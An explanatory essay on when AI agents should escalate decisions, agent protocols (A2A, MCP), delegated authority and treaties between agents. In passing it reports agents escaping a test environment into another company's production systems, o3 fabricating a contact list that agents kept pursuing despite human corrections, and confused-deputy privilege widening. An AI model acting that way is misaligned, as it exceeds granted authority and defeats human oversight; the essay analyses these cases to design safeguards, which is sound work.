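Some cases within a local agent's remit will be too hard for it, however carefully the owner defines that remit. The agent therefore needs a rule for escalation, which means passing a decision to a human or to an agent with a wider remit. Designers assign whole classes of decisions in advance, whereas the agent escalates individual cases as it works.

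### The basic rule

An agent should pass a case up when the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the loss from asking and waiting. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. The local agent is right 80% of the time, a wider agent is right 95% of the time, and asking, including the delay, takes away 10. Keeping the case yields 80 on average and passing it up yields 95 − 10 = 85, so the agent should pass it up.

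With these costs, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 85%. That threshold is the wider agent's chance of being right (95%) minus the cost of asking as a share of what is at stake (10%). *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. The formula in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) would put the threshold at 90%, because it assumes that the human is always right. That assumption makes sense when the question is what the human wants, but otherwise the formula sends too many cases up.

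The agent has to work with an estimate of its own accuracy, which may be wrong.

| Actual accuracy | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | Average value | Loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Passes up | 85 | 0 |
| 80% | 84% | Passes up | 85 | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | Keeps | 80 | 5 |
| 92% | 80% | Passes up | 85 | 7 |

An agent that wrongly believes it is right 90% of the time keeps the case, because 90% is above the 85% threshold. A smaller error, such as an estimate of 84%, does no harm because the agent still passes the case up.

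An agent needs to know which cases it is likely to get wrong, as well as its average accuracy. Suppose the 80% comes from equal numbers of easy cases, where the agent is right 98% of the time, and hard ones, where it is right 62% of the time. If the agent can tell them apart, it can keep the easy cases and pass up the hard ones, so that 91.5% of decisions are right, compared with 85% if it knows only its average and passes everything up.

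Difficulty alone is not a reason to ask, though. If the wider agent were right on only 70% of the hard cases, asking about them would yield 60, which is less than the 62 the local agent gets by itself.

### Handing over control and taking it back

Researchers studied this problem long before language models, under the name "adjustable autonomy". Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe a system that their research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each researcher had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user as a speaker.

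An early version of the Friday agent learned from its user's answers when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday agent cancelled the weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly following a rule it had learned.

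Scerri and colleagues concluded that a one-time choice between asking and acting was too rigid for a team. They replaced it with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of handovers and schedule changes. For example, the strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then returns the decision to the agent. In a longer strategy, the agent asks, postpones the meeting to buy time, and decides alone only if there is still no reply. To choose between strategies, the agent weighs how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much harm is done by keeping everyone waiting, and how much disruption a postponement would cause.

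A time limit changes the calculation in the earlier example. Suppose asking subtracts the full 10 whether or not a reply arrives in time, and the local agent decides alone if none does. Asking then yields 85 with a reply and 70 without one. Keeping the case yields 80, so asking is better only if the chance of a timely reply is above two-thirds.

Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions, although usually only a meeting was at stake. Some users still wanted to override the calculation, so the group let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask them. For serious decisions, these fixed constraints may be more valuable than the calculation, because they work even when the agent's estimates are wrong.

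### Learning to defer

In a later line of research, called learning to defer, a program learns whether to answer a case or send it to an expert. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The program learns its answers and its rule for deferring together, so its training can focus on the cases it will keep.

Most such methods decide once per case, but in Shaikh's version a language model can hand over partway through an answer. It repeatedly estimates whether the finished answer will be right, and passes the work to a stronger model if the estimate falls too low. Continuing for a while can be worthwhile even when the estimate is low, because the next few steps may show whether the answer will be right. Shaikh proves that the avoidable cost depends on how accurate the estimate is, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a cleverer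 rule for when to hand over. In a trial with two small coding models, handing over midway did better than checking finished answers at the same cost. However, a model that is confidently wrong doesn't hand over, because its estimate stays too high.

The burden of asking also depends on who else is asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it can withdraw the question.

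Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each agent separately is optimal, because the question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

This result is awkward for subsidiarity because decisions can stay local, but the agents share a queue for a person's attention. In the model, a central controller that knows how urgent every task is manages that queue. Agents with different owners would have a reason to exaggerate their urgency, much as the bus agents had a reason to misreport their ideal departures. Giving each owner a fixed allowance of questions would limit the exaggeration, but an urgent case would sometimes have to wait behind a trivial one.

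### How well models know their limits

These rules depend on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, and current models differ greatly in how readily they admit that they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Roughly, it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

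The rate was 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

Suppose two local agents can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 4% of the other 30 wrongly and declines the rest, so it makes about one error. The second answers 59% of them wrongly, which is about 18 errors, or a fifth of all the answers it gives. Under a local-first rule, the first agent's owner could perhaps let it decide when to ask. The second agent would keep most of the cases it should pass up, so its owner would need triggers that don't rely on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty, such as a spending limit, a list of serious harms or a check by another model.

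A model's general ability is a poor guide to its restraint. Only one model was more accurate than Astra in this test, while LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%. A model can have both knowledge and restraint. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon, at high effort, first on the test's overall score in October. Restraint can also change abruptly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An owner who has tuned an agent's escalation rule for one model should retest the rule when the supplier replaces that model.

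The rate measures only one kind of failure, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect zero. Recalling facts is also a much narrower task than deciding whether to close a road.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju more directly tested how models choose between acting and escalating, using records of real human decisions on matters such as loans, hotel bookings and toxic comments. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked each model whether to act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. The researchers estimated that Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half its cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

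When the models were not given the accuracy figure, they overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An agent like this would misjudge which cases to keep and which to pass up, despite a nearly correct average.

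DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught the rule to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by training it to work out the expected cost of acting before it chose. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including in a domain it had not been trained on. When they stopped giving it an accuracy figure, it made figures up, and its success rate fell to about 84%. A designer who can measure an agent's accuracy on each type of case should probably give the agent that number instead of asking it to guess.

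Agents also have to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled a few essential details in each. The agents usually came across these gaps only as they worked, and could ask a simulated human about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given every detail, but only 39% when it had to ask about the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. On the programming tasks, no model reached 10% when it had to ask.

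The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Both models date from early 2026 and newer ones have since overtaken them, and the test is severe because an agent must resolve every gap to pass a task. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one domain to the other.

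### Hoarding decisions and passing everything up

An agent might also keep too many decisions because its owner bears only part of the loss from a mistake. Suppose that of the 100 at stake in the first example, 40 belongs to the owner and 60 to the neighbours, while the owner pays the whole cost of asking. Keeping the case is worth 32 to the owner, and passing it up is worth 38 − 10 = 28. An agent loyal to its owner will therefore keep the case, even if it knows its own accuracy perfectly. Yet asking would leave the owner and neighbours 5 better off in total. If the neighbours paid 60% of the cost, asking would be worth 38 − 4 = 34 to the owner, and the agent would pass the case up.

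Agents may also disregard the answers they get. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in mid-2025 in which OpenAI's o3, while helping to organise an event, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and four agents then searched for the list for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

An agent that passes everything up fails less visibly, because each referral looks prudent. Its owner may prefer this if the owner is blamed for the agent's mistakes but not for the coordinator's. The coordinator then makes all the decisions without the local knowledge that justified having a local agent, even though nobody has formally changed the division of authority.

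Passing a request up can also widen an agent's powers. Reid and colleagues warn of a "confused deputy", an agent that carries out a request another agent had no authority to make. For example, a local agent that isn't allowed to spend money could send a purchase request to a coordinator that is, and the coordinator could treat the request as already approved. They propose checking the authority for every privileged action at the moment the agent takes it.

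### Overloaded reviewers

The wider decision-maker's 95% accuracy in the example can also fall if agents pass up too many cases. If it drops below 90%, passing the case up yields less than 80, and the local agent should have kept it. Each agent may be right to ask, given the decision-maker's past accuracy, but together they can overload it until its decisions are no longer accurate enough to justify asking.

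Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated outputs and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they can lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

Some workplaces already face this pressure. Wang and colleagues cite an internal study at Anthropic in which employees juggled competing requests from agents and built tools to sort them. They also mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that staff can adjust when the company is short of people. Escalating less at busy times follows from the basic rule, since staff have less time to answer then. But it also makes a customer's chance of reaching a human depend on how many staff are working.

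Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. Automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This seems particularly useful, because a high approval rate could mean either that the agents are doing well or that reviewers aren't reading what they approve.

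### Logs, deadlines and objections

Civic AI's main safeguard is its flood-relief agent's log of handoffs. Such a log would help an auditor spot an agent that passes up trivial cases, or a steward that never gives a case back. The auditor could not use it to find cases that the agent wrongly kept, since those produce no handoff to log. To find them, someone has to sample the decisions that the agent kept, or plant cases that it should pass up.

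Logging the length of a handoff is also weaker than limiting it. A firm limit would return authority to the local agent unless someone renewed the handoff. The agent also needs a separate limit on how long it waits for a reply, and the experience with Friday suggests that what the agent does when time runs out matters as much as the limit. A small, reversible step, such as a postponement, is usually safer than making the final decision, provided there is a cap on how often the agent can repeat it.

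The European Union's objection procedure addresses the opposite danger, that the centre takes a decision it should have left to a lower level. National parliaments can force a review of a draft law if enough of them object. Each country's parliament has two votes, whatever the country's size. If a majority of the votes are against an ordinary law and the Commission still wants to go ahead, the Council or the European Parliament can stop it on subsidiarity grounds.

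A federation of agents could copy much of this, and software could file objections within seconds. Votes would have to belong to principals instead of agents, or an owner could win by starting more copies. The federation would also need a rule for members that don't respond. In the EU, a proposal goes ahead if too few parliaments object in time, which is tolerable for legislation that takes months. Agents act much faster, so it would be safer to let a coordinator take over immediately only in emergencies, and to have its authority lapse unless the members confirm it.

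The European Commission reviews its own drafts, but a coordinator should not judge objections to its own takeovers. Both the local agent and the people affected by a decision should be able to send a case up, since those people may notice a mistake that the agent is confident it hasn't made. Civic AI's treaties provide for passing on appeals, but people can appeal only if they know that an agent made the decision and where to complain.

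## What do today's agent protocols settle?

Before one company's agent can pass a case to another company's, the two must find, identify and message each other. That takes a protocol, a technical standard that both sides follow. The main one for this purpose is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Before A2A, engineers had to write custom code to connect each pair of agents.

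### An order under A2A, step by step

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent wants to buy 400 boxes of dressings from the sales agent of a supplier it has never dealt with. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describe how such an exchange works.

1. The hospital's agent fetches the supplier's *agent card*, a file that sits at the same standard location on every participating company's web domain. It can also get the card from a registry, or an engineer can supply it by hand.
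2. The card gives the agent's name and owner, the addresses where it takes requests, the ways to authenticate, and its skills, each with a description and sample requests.
3. The hospital's agent authenticates by one of the listed methods, such as a secret key, and sends a message. The message can contain text, files or structured data.
4. The supplier's agent either answers at once or opens a *task* with its own identifier. The task moves from "submitted" to "working". It pauses if the supplier's agent needs more information or an authorisation it lacks, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
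5. The result comes back as an *artifact*, such as a document or a data file. Here it would be an order confirmation.

By default, the hospital's agent waits until the task ends or pauses. This suits a five-second task better than a twenty-minute one. For longer tasks, the agent can check the status periodically, keep a connection open, or provide an address for updates. The same update may arrive at that address twice, so the hospital's software must recognise duplicates.

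The hospital's agent can see the card, the task's states and whatever the supplier's agent returns, but not that agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This fits federation well because each company keeps full control of its own agent, but the hospital has to judge the supplier's agent by its results.

### How the Model Context Protocol differs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to a tool or data source. Agents often use both MCP and A2A. For example, the supplier's agent might look up stock in the warehouse database through MCP while it deals with the hospital's agent through A2A.

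The choice between MCP and A2A can move a decision from one organisation to another, even though it looks like a technical matter. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, divides work between the two protocols according to who decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the requesting agent interprets them. An agent reached through A2A chooses the data and definitions itself. If the hospital's agent reads the supplier's stock table through MCP, the hospital decides what counts as "available", but if it asks the supplier's sales agent through A2A, the supplier decides.

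Eon's assistant consists of a coordinating agent and just over twenty specialists. Most of them run inside one program and need no protocol. Three kinds had to run separately: an agent with credentials that the rest of the assistant should not have, an agent on a different release schedule, and agents that customers wanted to connect themselves, whose code Eon would never see. Custom connections would have worked for the first two, so only the customers' agents required a common standard.

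### Who governs the standards

In June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. On 17 August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Trent (2026) points out in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that this hardly changed A2A's ownership, since A2A had been with the Linux Foundation for over a year.

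*A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own announcement, says this "neutral governance" protects the standard from any single vendor. Breaking changes are debated in public steering meetings. Neutrality between vendors is worth having, but it is narrower than the shared rule of a federation, since it gives no voice to the patients and ward staff whom an order affects. The foundation also governs only the text of the standard. A2A has no central operator, so nobody supervises the agents that use it.

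Two older standards bodies work on related problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic standards, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does the same for the web. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF groups. One is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, but it includes no means of enforcing that preference. The other, Web Bot Auth, wants automated visitors to prove their identity cryptographically. The W3C's contributions to agent identity include Verifiable Credentials, a format for digitally signed claims that some agent-identity systems already use.

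Flanagan found less duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft on how agents should authenticate and obtain permission, says, however, that many efforts in this area "develop solutions in isolation". Both may be right, because Flanagan compared the two organisations' programmes, while the draft concerns one problem that many groups are working on. The draft is a working document and expires in January 2027.

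A newer group aims instead to let agents share customers' information. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) reported on 7 December that Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the software company Notion were developing standards for this. Their open letter, Interoperable Context (2026), is about what a customer can carry from one agent to another, such as instructions, documents and a knowledge base. It names MCP as a foundation and doesn't mention A2A.

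The letter therefore deals more with exit, a customer's ability to switch providers, than with how agents treat each other. Under it, providers may keep conversation histories and memories private. A hospital could then take its documents to a rival's agent but lose whatever the old agent had learned about its suppliers, and that loss might be the main obstacle to leaving. The companies commit to expanding support for common standards but set no deadline.

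### How many companies use A2A?

How widely A2A has been adopted depends heavily on what one counts. The A2A project reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol, that the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for it, and that it is in production use in supply chains and finance. But backing a standard takes little effort, and a cloud service can support a protocol even if few customers turn it on.

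Rijo gives a much lower figure for November 2026, with only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. With so few firms, the result could easily change with the choice of firms or the definition of "use", so it is only a rough sign that use lags behind support. Rijo also describes advertising agents that buy and sell ad space. The industry's reference agents mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries.

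Agent cards are easier to count because they are public. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page in the directory APIs.io, listed 421 providers with a card in September 2026. Of these, 258 passed its checks against version 1.0. Another 36 had the card at an old location where current agents do not look. The page concluded that the format was "fragmenting faster than it is spreading".

The checks may be partly wrong. The directory marks a card down for using the field "supportedInterfaces", which according to Ghumare is the correct name in version 1.0, so some of the cards that fail could be following the new version correctly. A published card also shows only that a company is willing to take requests, not whether it receives any.

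Dougherty (2026), a developer who likes A2A, wrote in September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that the protocol "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced teams of agents still ran on a single machine. This agrees with what Reid and colleagues found when they asked companies in mid-2026. A2A seems to be widely available but lightly used, particularly between companies.

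### When a valid message means two things

Suppose the hospital's agent asks for its dressings "by Friday". The hospital wants them on the ward by then, but the supplier's agent thinks they only have to leave the warehouse. Both agents follow the protocol and the task is marked as completed, but the ward has no dressings over the weekend.

A2A doesn't define what an agent's skills mean, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. A skill is a name with some tags and examples, and a language model or a table that somebody maintains must match it to a job. Requests have no standard field for the skill they call on, so the receiving agent infers the job from the text.

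Agents can misunderstand each other even inside a single company. At Eon, "active customer" legitimately means different things to different teams and regions, so the right answer depends on who is asking. A2A has no dedicated place for the user's identity, so Eon's engineers put it into the field that groups messages into a conversation. This works because they run the agents on both sides. Version 1.0 of A2A warns against filling in that field without knowing how the other side will process it, and engineers wouldn't know that about a stranger's agent.

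Eon's engineers had more trouble with provenance, the record of where an answer came from. An agent might report that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, but a colleague who received the number had no way to check it. The engineers wrote an extension to the protocol that sends the provenance along with the answer. In the dressings case, the same approach could require the confirmation to include the supplier's definition of the delivery date, which would give the hospital's agent a chance to notice the mismatch.

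Agents built on language models still need shared definitions, even though they can discuss what "Friday" means. A2A supports such discussions with a task state in which the supplier's agent pauses and waits for more information. But one of the agents has to notice the ambiguity first, and Trinh and colleagues found that models often fail to ask about missing details.

### Whose authority does a request carry?

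A2A provides a formal way to request authorisation but doesn't define what "authorised" means. If the supplier's agent needs a permission it lacks, it marks the task as requiring authorisation. The hospital's agent can then grant the request, negotiate or refuse. If it is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up, until the request reaches someone who can decide. This gives agents with different owners a standard way to escalate requests.

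The protocol requires an agent to check every caller's right to see or change a task, so the hospital can't list other customers' orders. But AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project on agent identity that began at Cisco, notes in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the protocol deliberately doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The working draft of the specification adds that a permission obtained during one pause must not be assumed to cover later messages on the same task, unless something outside the core protocol provides for it. If a manager at the hospital approves a higher price for the dressings, the two companies have to supply their own rules on whether that approval extends to a substitute brand the next day.

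If an approver sent a password or key back down through the chain, every agent along the way could read it. The specification therefore recommends a separate channel for such credentials.

The limits on a user's authority can also get lost as agents pass a task along. Suppose a ward manager may spend up to £5,000. The manager asks the hospital's assistant for dressings, the assistant passes the request to the purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent calls the payment system. The payment system may be able to identify only the purchasing agent, which can spend £500,000, and so have no way to apply the manager's limit. Trent considers this the usual outcome and gives the example of an agent that can export 50,000 customer records because the account it runs under can.

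The cause is the token, a digital pass that shows a system what its holder may do. Trent compares several ways of handling the token at a gateway, the software that relays an agent's requests to a tool.

| What the gateway sends | What the payment system learns | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own token | Only the agent | The user's limits disappear |
| The user's token, unchanged | Only the user | The token was meant for another system, and MCP's specification advises against reusing it |
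| A note of the user's details | The user, if the note is genuine | The system may be unable to verify the note |
| A new token for the user | Only the user | No record that an agent acted |
| A new token naming both | The user and the agent | Every handover has to preserve it |

The last of these is best for accountability because it identifies both who acted and on whose behalf. An existing internet standard already describes how to issue such tokens. But neither A2A nor MCP requires a gateway to do so, and using the agent's own token is easier.

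AGNTCY would go further and tie the permission to a single task. Its illustration shows a token that lists the person, each agent in the chain, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. Nobody issues this token yet. AGNTCY's system can currently enforce only standing authority, which is set by a list of the tools an agent may use and the ones that need a human's approval each time. An agent with standing authority to restart servers can do so during any task, whereas a task-bound token could limit it to restarting one payments server for one job.

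Even with that token, a server couldn't check every condition a person puts on a task. An engineer might tell an agent to find out why a website's checkout is slow and fix it "if that's safe". A server can check whether the agent may restart the payments service, but not whether a restart is safe in the sense the engineer meant.

AGNTCY's argument for narrower permissions starts from a security test at OpenAI in which agents escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. This incident supports the argument less than it seems to, because narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with the credentials it has been given, while an agent that exploits an unknown flaw bypasses permissions altogether. The ward manager's lost spending limit is a more ordinary failure, and task-bound tokens would address it directly.

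Companies also need to recognise each other's agents. Under the common login standard OAuth, someone usually has to register each agent with each partner in advance, so a company with 20 agents and 30 partners would need 600 registrations. An IETF draft would let an agent use a web address as its identity and publish its public keys there. MCP's July 2026 revision already recommends this where no registration exists. AGNTCY offers a signed badge for the same purpose. A badge can prove who published an agent, but companies must still decide whether to trust that publisher.

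### What an agent may take, and what it owes

A2A does not limit how much an agent takes. An agent can buy a supplier's whole stock with valid, authenticated messages, because the quantity is just a number inside the message.

The protocol also doesn't enforce an agent's commitments. The supplier's agent decides when its own task is "completed". A completed task accepts no further messages, so if the boxes never arrive, the hospital's agent has to open a new task to complain, and the supplier's agent may reject it. Payment also happens outside A2A, under a separate protocol that Google Cloud and PayPal are working on.

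A2A's strict duties concern the exchange of messages. For example, an agent whose card doesn't offer notifications must return a particular error to anyone who asks for them. Duties about fair shares, delivery and redress would have to come from a treaty between the agents or their principals. A2A allows for one, because an agent can declare an extension on its card and other agents can choose to use it.

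### One standard or several?

One argument for a single standard is that it reduces the number of connections companies have to build. Fifty companies with one agent each form 1,225 pairs. Without a standard, each pair that wants to work together needs its own connection. With one standard, each company builds a single interface. If the companies split evenly between two rival standards, 625 of the pairs, just over half, use different standards. Those pairs can still connect if some companies support both standards or someone runs a translator, though at extra cost.

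There are many agent protocols. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) counts three different protocols with the initials ACP, along with AGNTCY, the Agent Network Protocol and a proposal to move agents off the web's usual transport system. Authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face released another, Agentic Resource Discovery, in the summer of 2026. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". A common standard protects customers from being tied to one vendor. Dougherty recommends A2A for this reason, since a developer who builds on it can change the software behind an agent without rebuilding everything that connects to it.

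The argument against settling protocols early is that the first rules are often poor. Version 1.0 of A2A broke software written for the previous version, and Ghumare admits that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong in its details. The JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. The disruption was bearable because few companies depended on A2A. With millions of agents in use, a correction that size might never happen. The habit of relying on the agent's own token worries me more than any badly named field, because it could become normal just because it is the easiest option.

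A2A makes it somewhat easier to change course. An agent's card can list an old and a new version side by side, and an extension lets a few companies try out a rule that everyone else ignores. The best policy probably differs by layer. Agreeing early on the form of messages does little harm. A common rule for delegated authority is also worth pursuing early, since a single company that drops the user's identity breaks the chain of delegation for everyone after it. Industries that use the term "delivery date" can define it themselves, much as subsidiarity would suggest.

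I would worry most about a single winner in discovery. A2A has no standard registry, so a company looking for an unfamiliar agent depends on whichever catalogue it consults, and Branscombe notes that whoever controls how services are found influences which ones are easy to find. Catalogues also depend on owners' descriptions of their own agents. At Eon, the description on a specialist agent's card determines when the coordinating agent calls on it, so an outside owner has the same reason to exaggerate as a bidder for a contract. A signature on the card proves who wrote the description but not that it is true. The operators of competing catalogues could at least check each other's listings, and a supplier left out of one catalogue could still reach customers through another.

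## What would a treaty between AI agents contain, and could it bind them?

A treaty between AI agents, or between their principals, could set the purchase limits that A2A lacks. Suppose three hospitals buy dressings from one supplier, which can make 900 boxes a week, enough for their wards. Each hospital's purchasing agent has a reason to build up a reserve in case of a shortage, but if all three do so, their orders will cause a shortage.

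### The terms

A workable treaty between the hospitals would need at least these terms.

| Term | What the hospitals might agree |
|---|---|
| Parties | The three hospitals are the members, and each lists the agents that may order for it. |
| Scope | The treaty covers dressings from this supplier and nothing else. |
| Resource limits | Each hospital may order up to 300 boxes a week, counting all its agents together. |
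| Information sharing | Each agent reports its stock and orders every night, without patient data. |
| Disputes | An arbitrator whom all three hospitals accept decides within two days. |
| Breach | A hospital that exceeds its limit pays the others for each extra box. |
| Amendment | Changing a limit takes the consent of all three hospitals, not just their agents. |
| Withdrawal | A hospital may leave after 30 days' notice, once it has paid what it owes. |

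Several of these terms close loopholes. If the limit applied to each agent, a hospital could double its share by starting a second agent. If a hospital could withdraw without notice, it could leave the day before a shortage, empty the warehouse and rejoin. Agents can also renegotiate in seconds, so a treaty that let them amend the limits themselves might change before any manager had read it.

Software can apply some treaty terms much more easily than others. It can check whether an order for 301 boxes exceeds a 300-box limit, but if the treaty allows extra boxes in an "emergency", somebody has to decide whether a busy weekend counts.

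### Whom the treaty binds

AI agents generally have no legal personality, so an agent cannot owe the other hospitals money. The penalty for a breach has to fall on its principal, the hospital.

It is less clear when an agent's promise commits its principal. Agency law governs when one person can act for another, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that AI agents raise its classic concerns: how to set an agent's authority, how to prevent rogue actions, and what third parties know. Suppose a purchasing agent promises to give up half its hospital's allocation, even though its instructions forbid it. The other hospitals may have had no way of knowing about those instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also draws on agency law and argues that the conventional remedies for disloyal or secretive agents have limits when the agent is an AI system.

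The hospitals can avoid much of this uncertainty by signing the treaty themselves and listing in it what their agents may promise. The agents would then settle only quantities and dates. If a dispute reached a court, the judge would interpret a fairly ordinary contract between organisations.

International law also places duties on parties other than the agent. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the first legally binding international AI treaty. The convention creates obligations for states, but not for agents, platforms or protocols.

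A contract can still guide an agent that has no legal duties. *Law Informs Code* (2022) suggests that AI systems could use contracts to work out what they owe one another. For that limited purpose, an AI system arguably doesn't need the intentions that the law expects of a contracting party. It only has to act on the terms, and getting it to do so is an engineering problem.

Engineering the agent doesn't restrain its owner, though. Reid and colleagues exclude cases in which a human principal doesn't follow the agreed rules from their framework. The hospitals would need to cover such cases, because a manager who fears a shortage may tell the agent to ignore the limit.

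### Agents that obey treaties between states

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a way to keep principals from using their agents to break a treaty, though it concerns treaties between states, not between agents. An agent would follow its principal's instructions loyally, except where they would violate a designated treaty. For example, two states could agree not to use AI agents for cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and each would deploy only agents that refuse to carry out such attacks. The proposal extends law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2025.

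An agent designed to comply with a treaty needs less monitoring. This appeals to states because it could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which might expose their secrets. The other side would still want proof that the state had deployed that agent and not one more obedient to the state.

In this scheme, states rather than the agents are parties to the treaty. States negotiate it and owe the duties, and Maas and Olasunkanmi would attribute an agent's actions to the state that deployed it. They consider legal personhood for agents unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. Their proposal leaves out agents that private actors deploy, so it does not cover agreements between companies.

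The hospitals could nevertheless borrow the design and have their agents refuse to order a 301st box even when a manager insists, though the manager could still phone the supplier and order the boxes directly. Before acting, a treaty-following agent would use computing time to consider whether its plan breaches the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. This assumption is much larger for a word like "emergency" than for a numerical limit. To address the difficulty of interpretation, Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss having agents apply the existing international rules of treaty interpretation, or writing special rules and setting up a body to settle disputes.

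### Four ways to make a promise credible

A treaty is easier to enforce if each member also gains by keeping it. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation where each member gains by breaking it instead. Suppose two of the hospitals can each either cooperate by ordering only what their wards need or defect by stockpiling. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other hospital does, a hospital gains 1 by defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

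Promising to cooperate doesn't help if players can break the promise without penalty, because their payoffs stay the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms that do change what a player can gain.

*Repeated dealings* let each hospital threaten to stop cooperating once the other defects. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, which makes five rounds on average. A hospital then gets 5 × 2 = 10 if both keep cooperating. If it defects in the first round, it gets 3, then 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total. With these payoffs, the threat works whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

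*Reputation* extends the threat to partners that may never meet again. Each agent can see how the other treated earlier partners and refuse to cooperate if it cheated them. But an honest agent that defected against a known cheat will look like a cheat itself, unless the record also shows how that partner had behaved before.

A *mediator* is a third-party coordinator that acts for everyone who delegates to it, according to a rule they can all read beforehand. Suppose its rule is to cooperate if both hospitals delegate, and to defect on behalf of a hospital that delegates alone. If the other hospital delegates, delegating yields 2 and acting independently yields at most 1. If the other hospital acts independently, delegating yields the same as defecting. So as long as the mediator follows its rule, a hospital never does worse by delegating than by acting independently.

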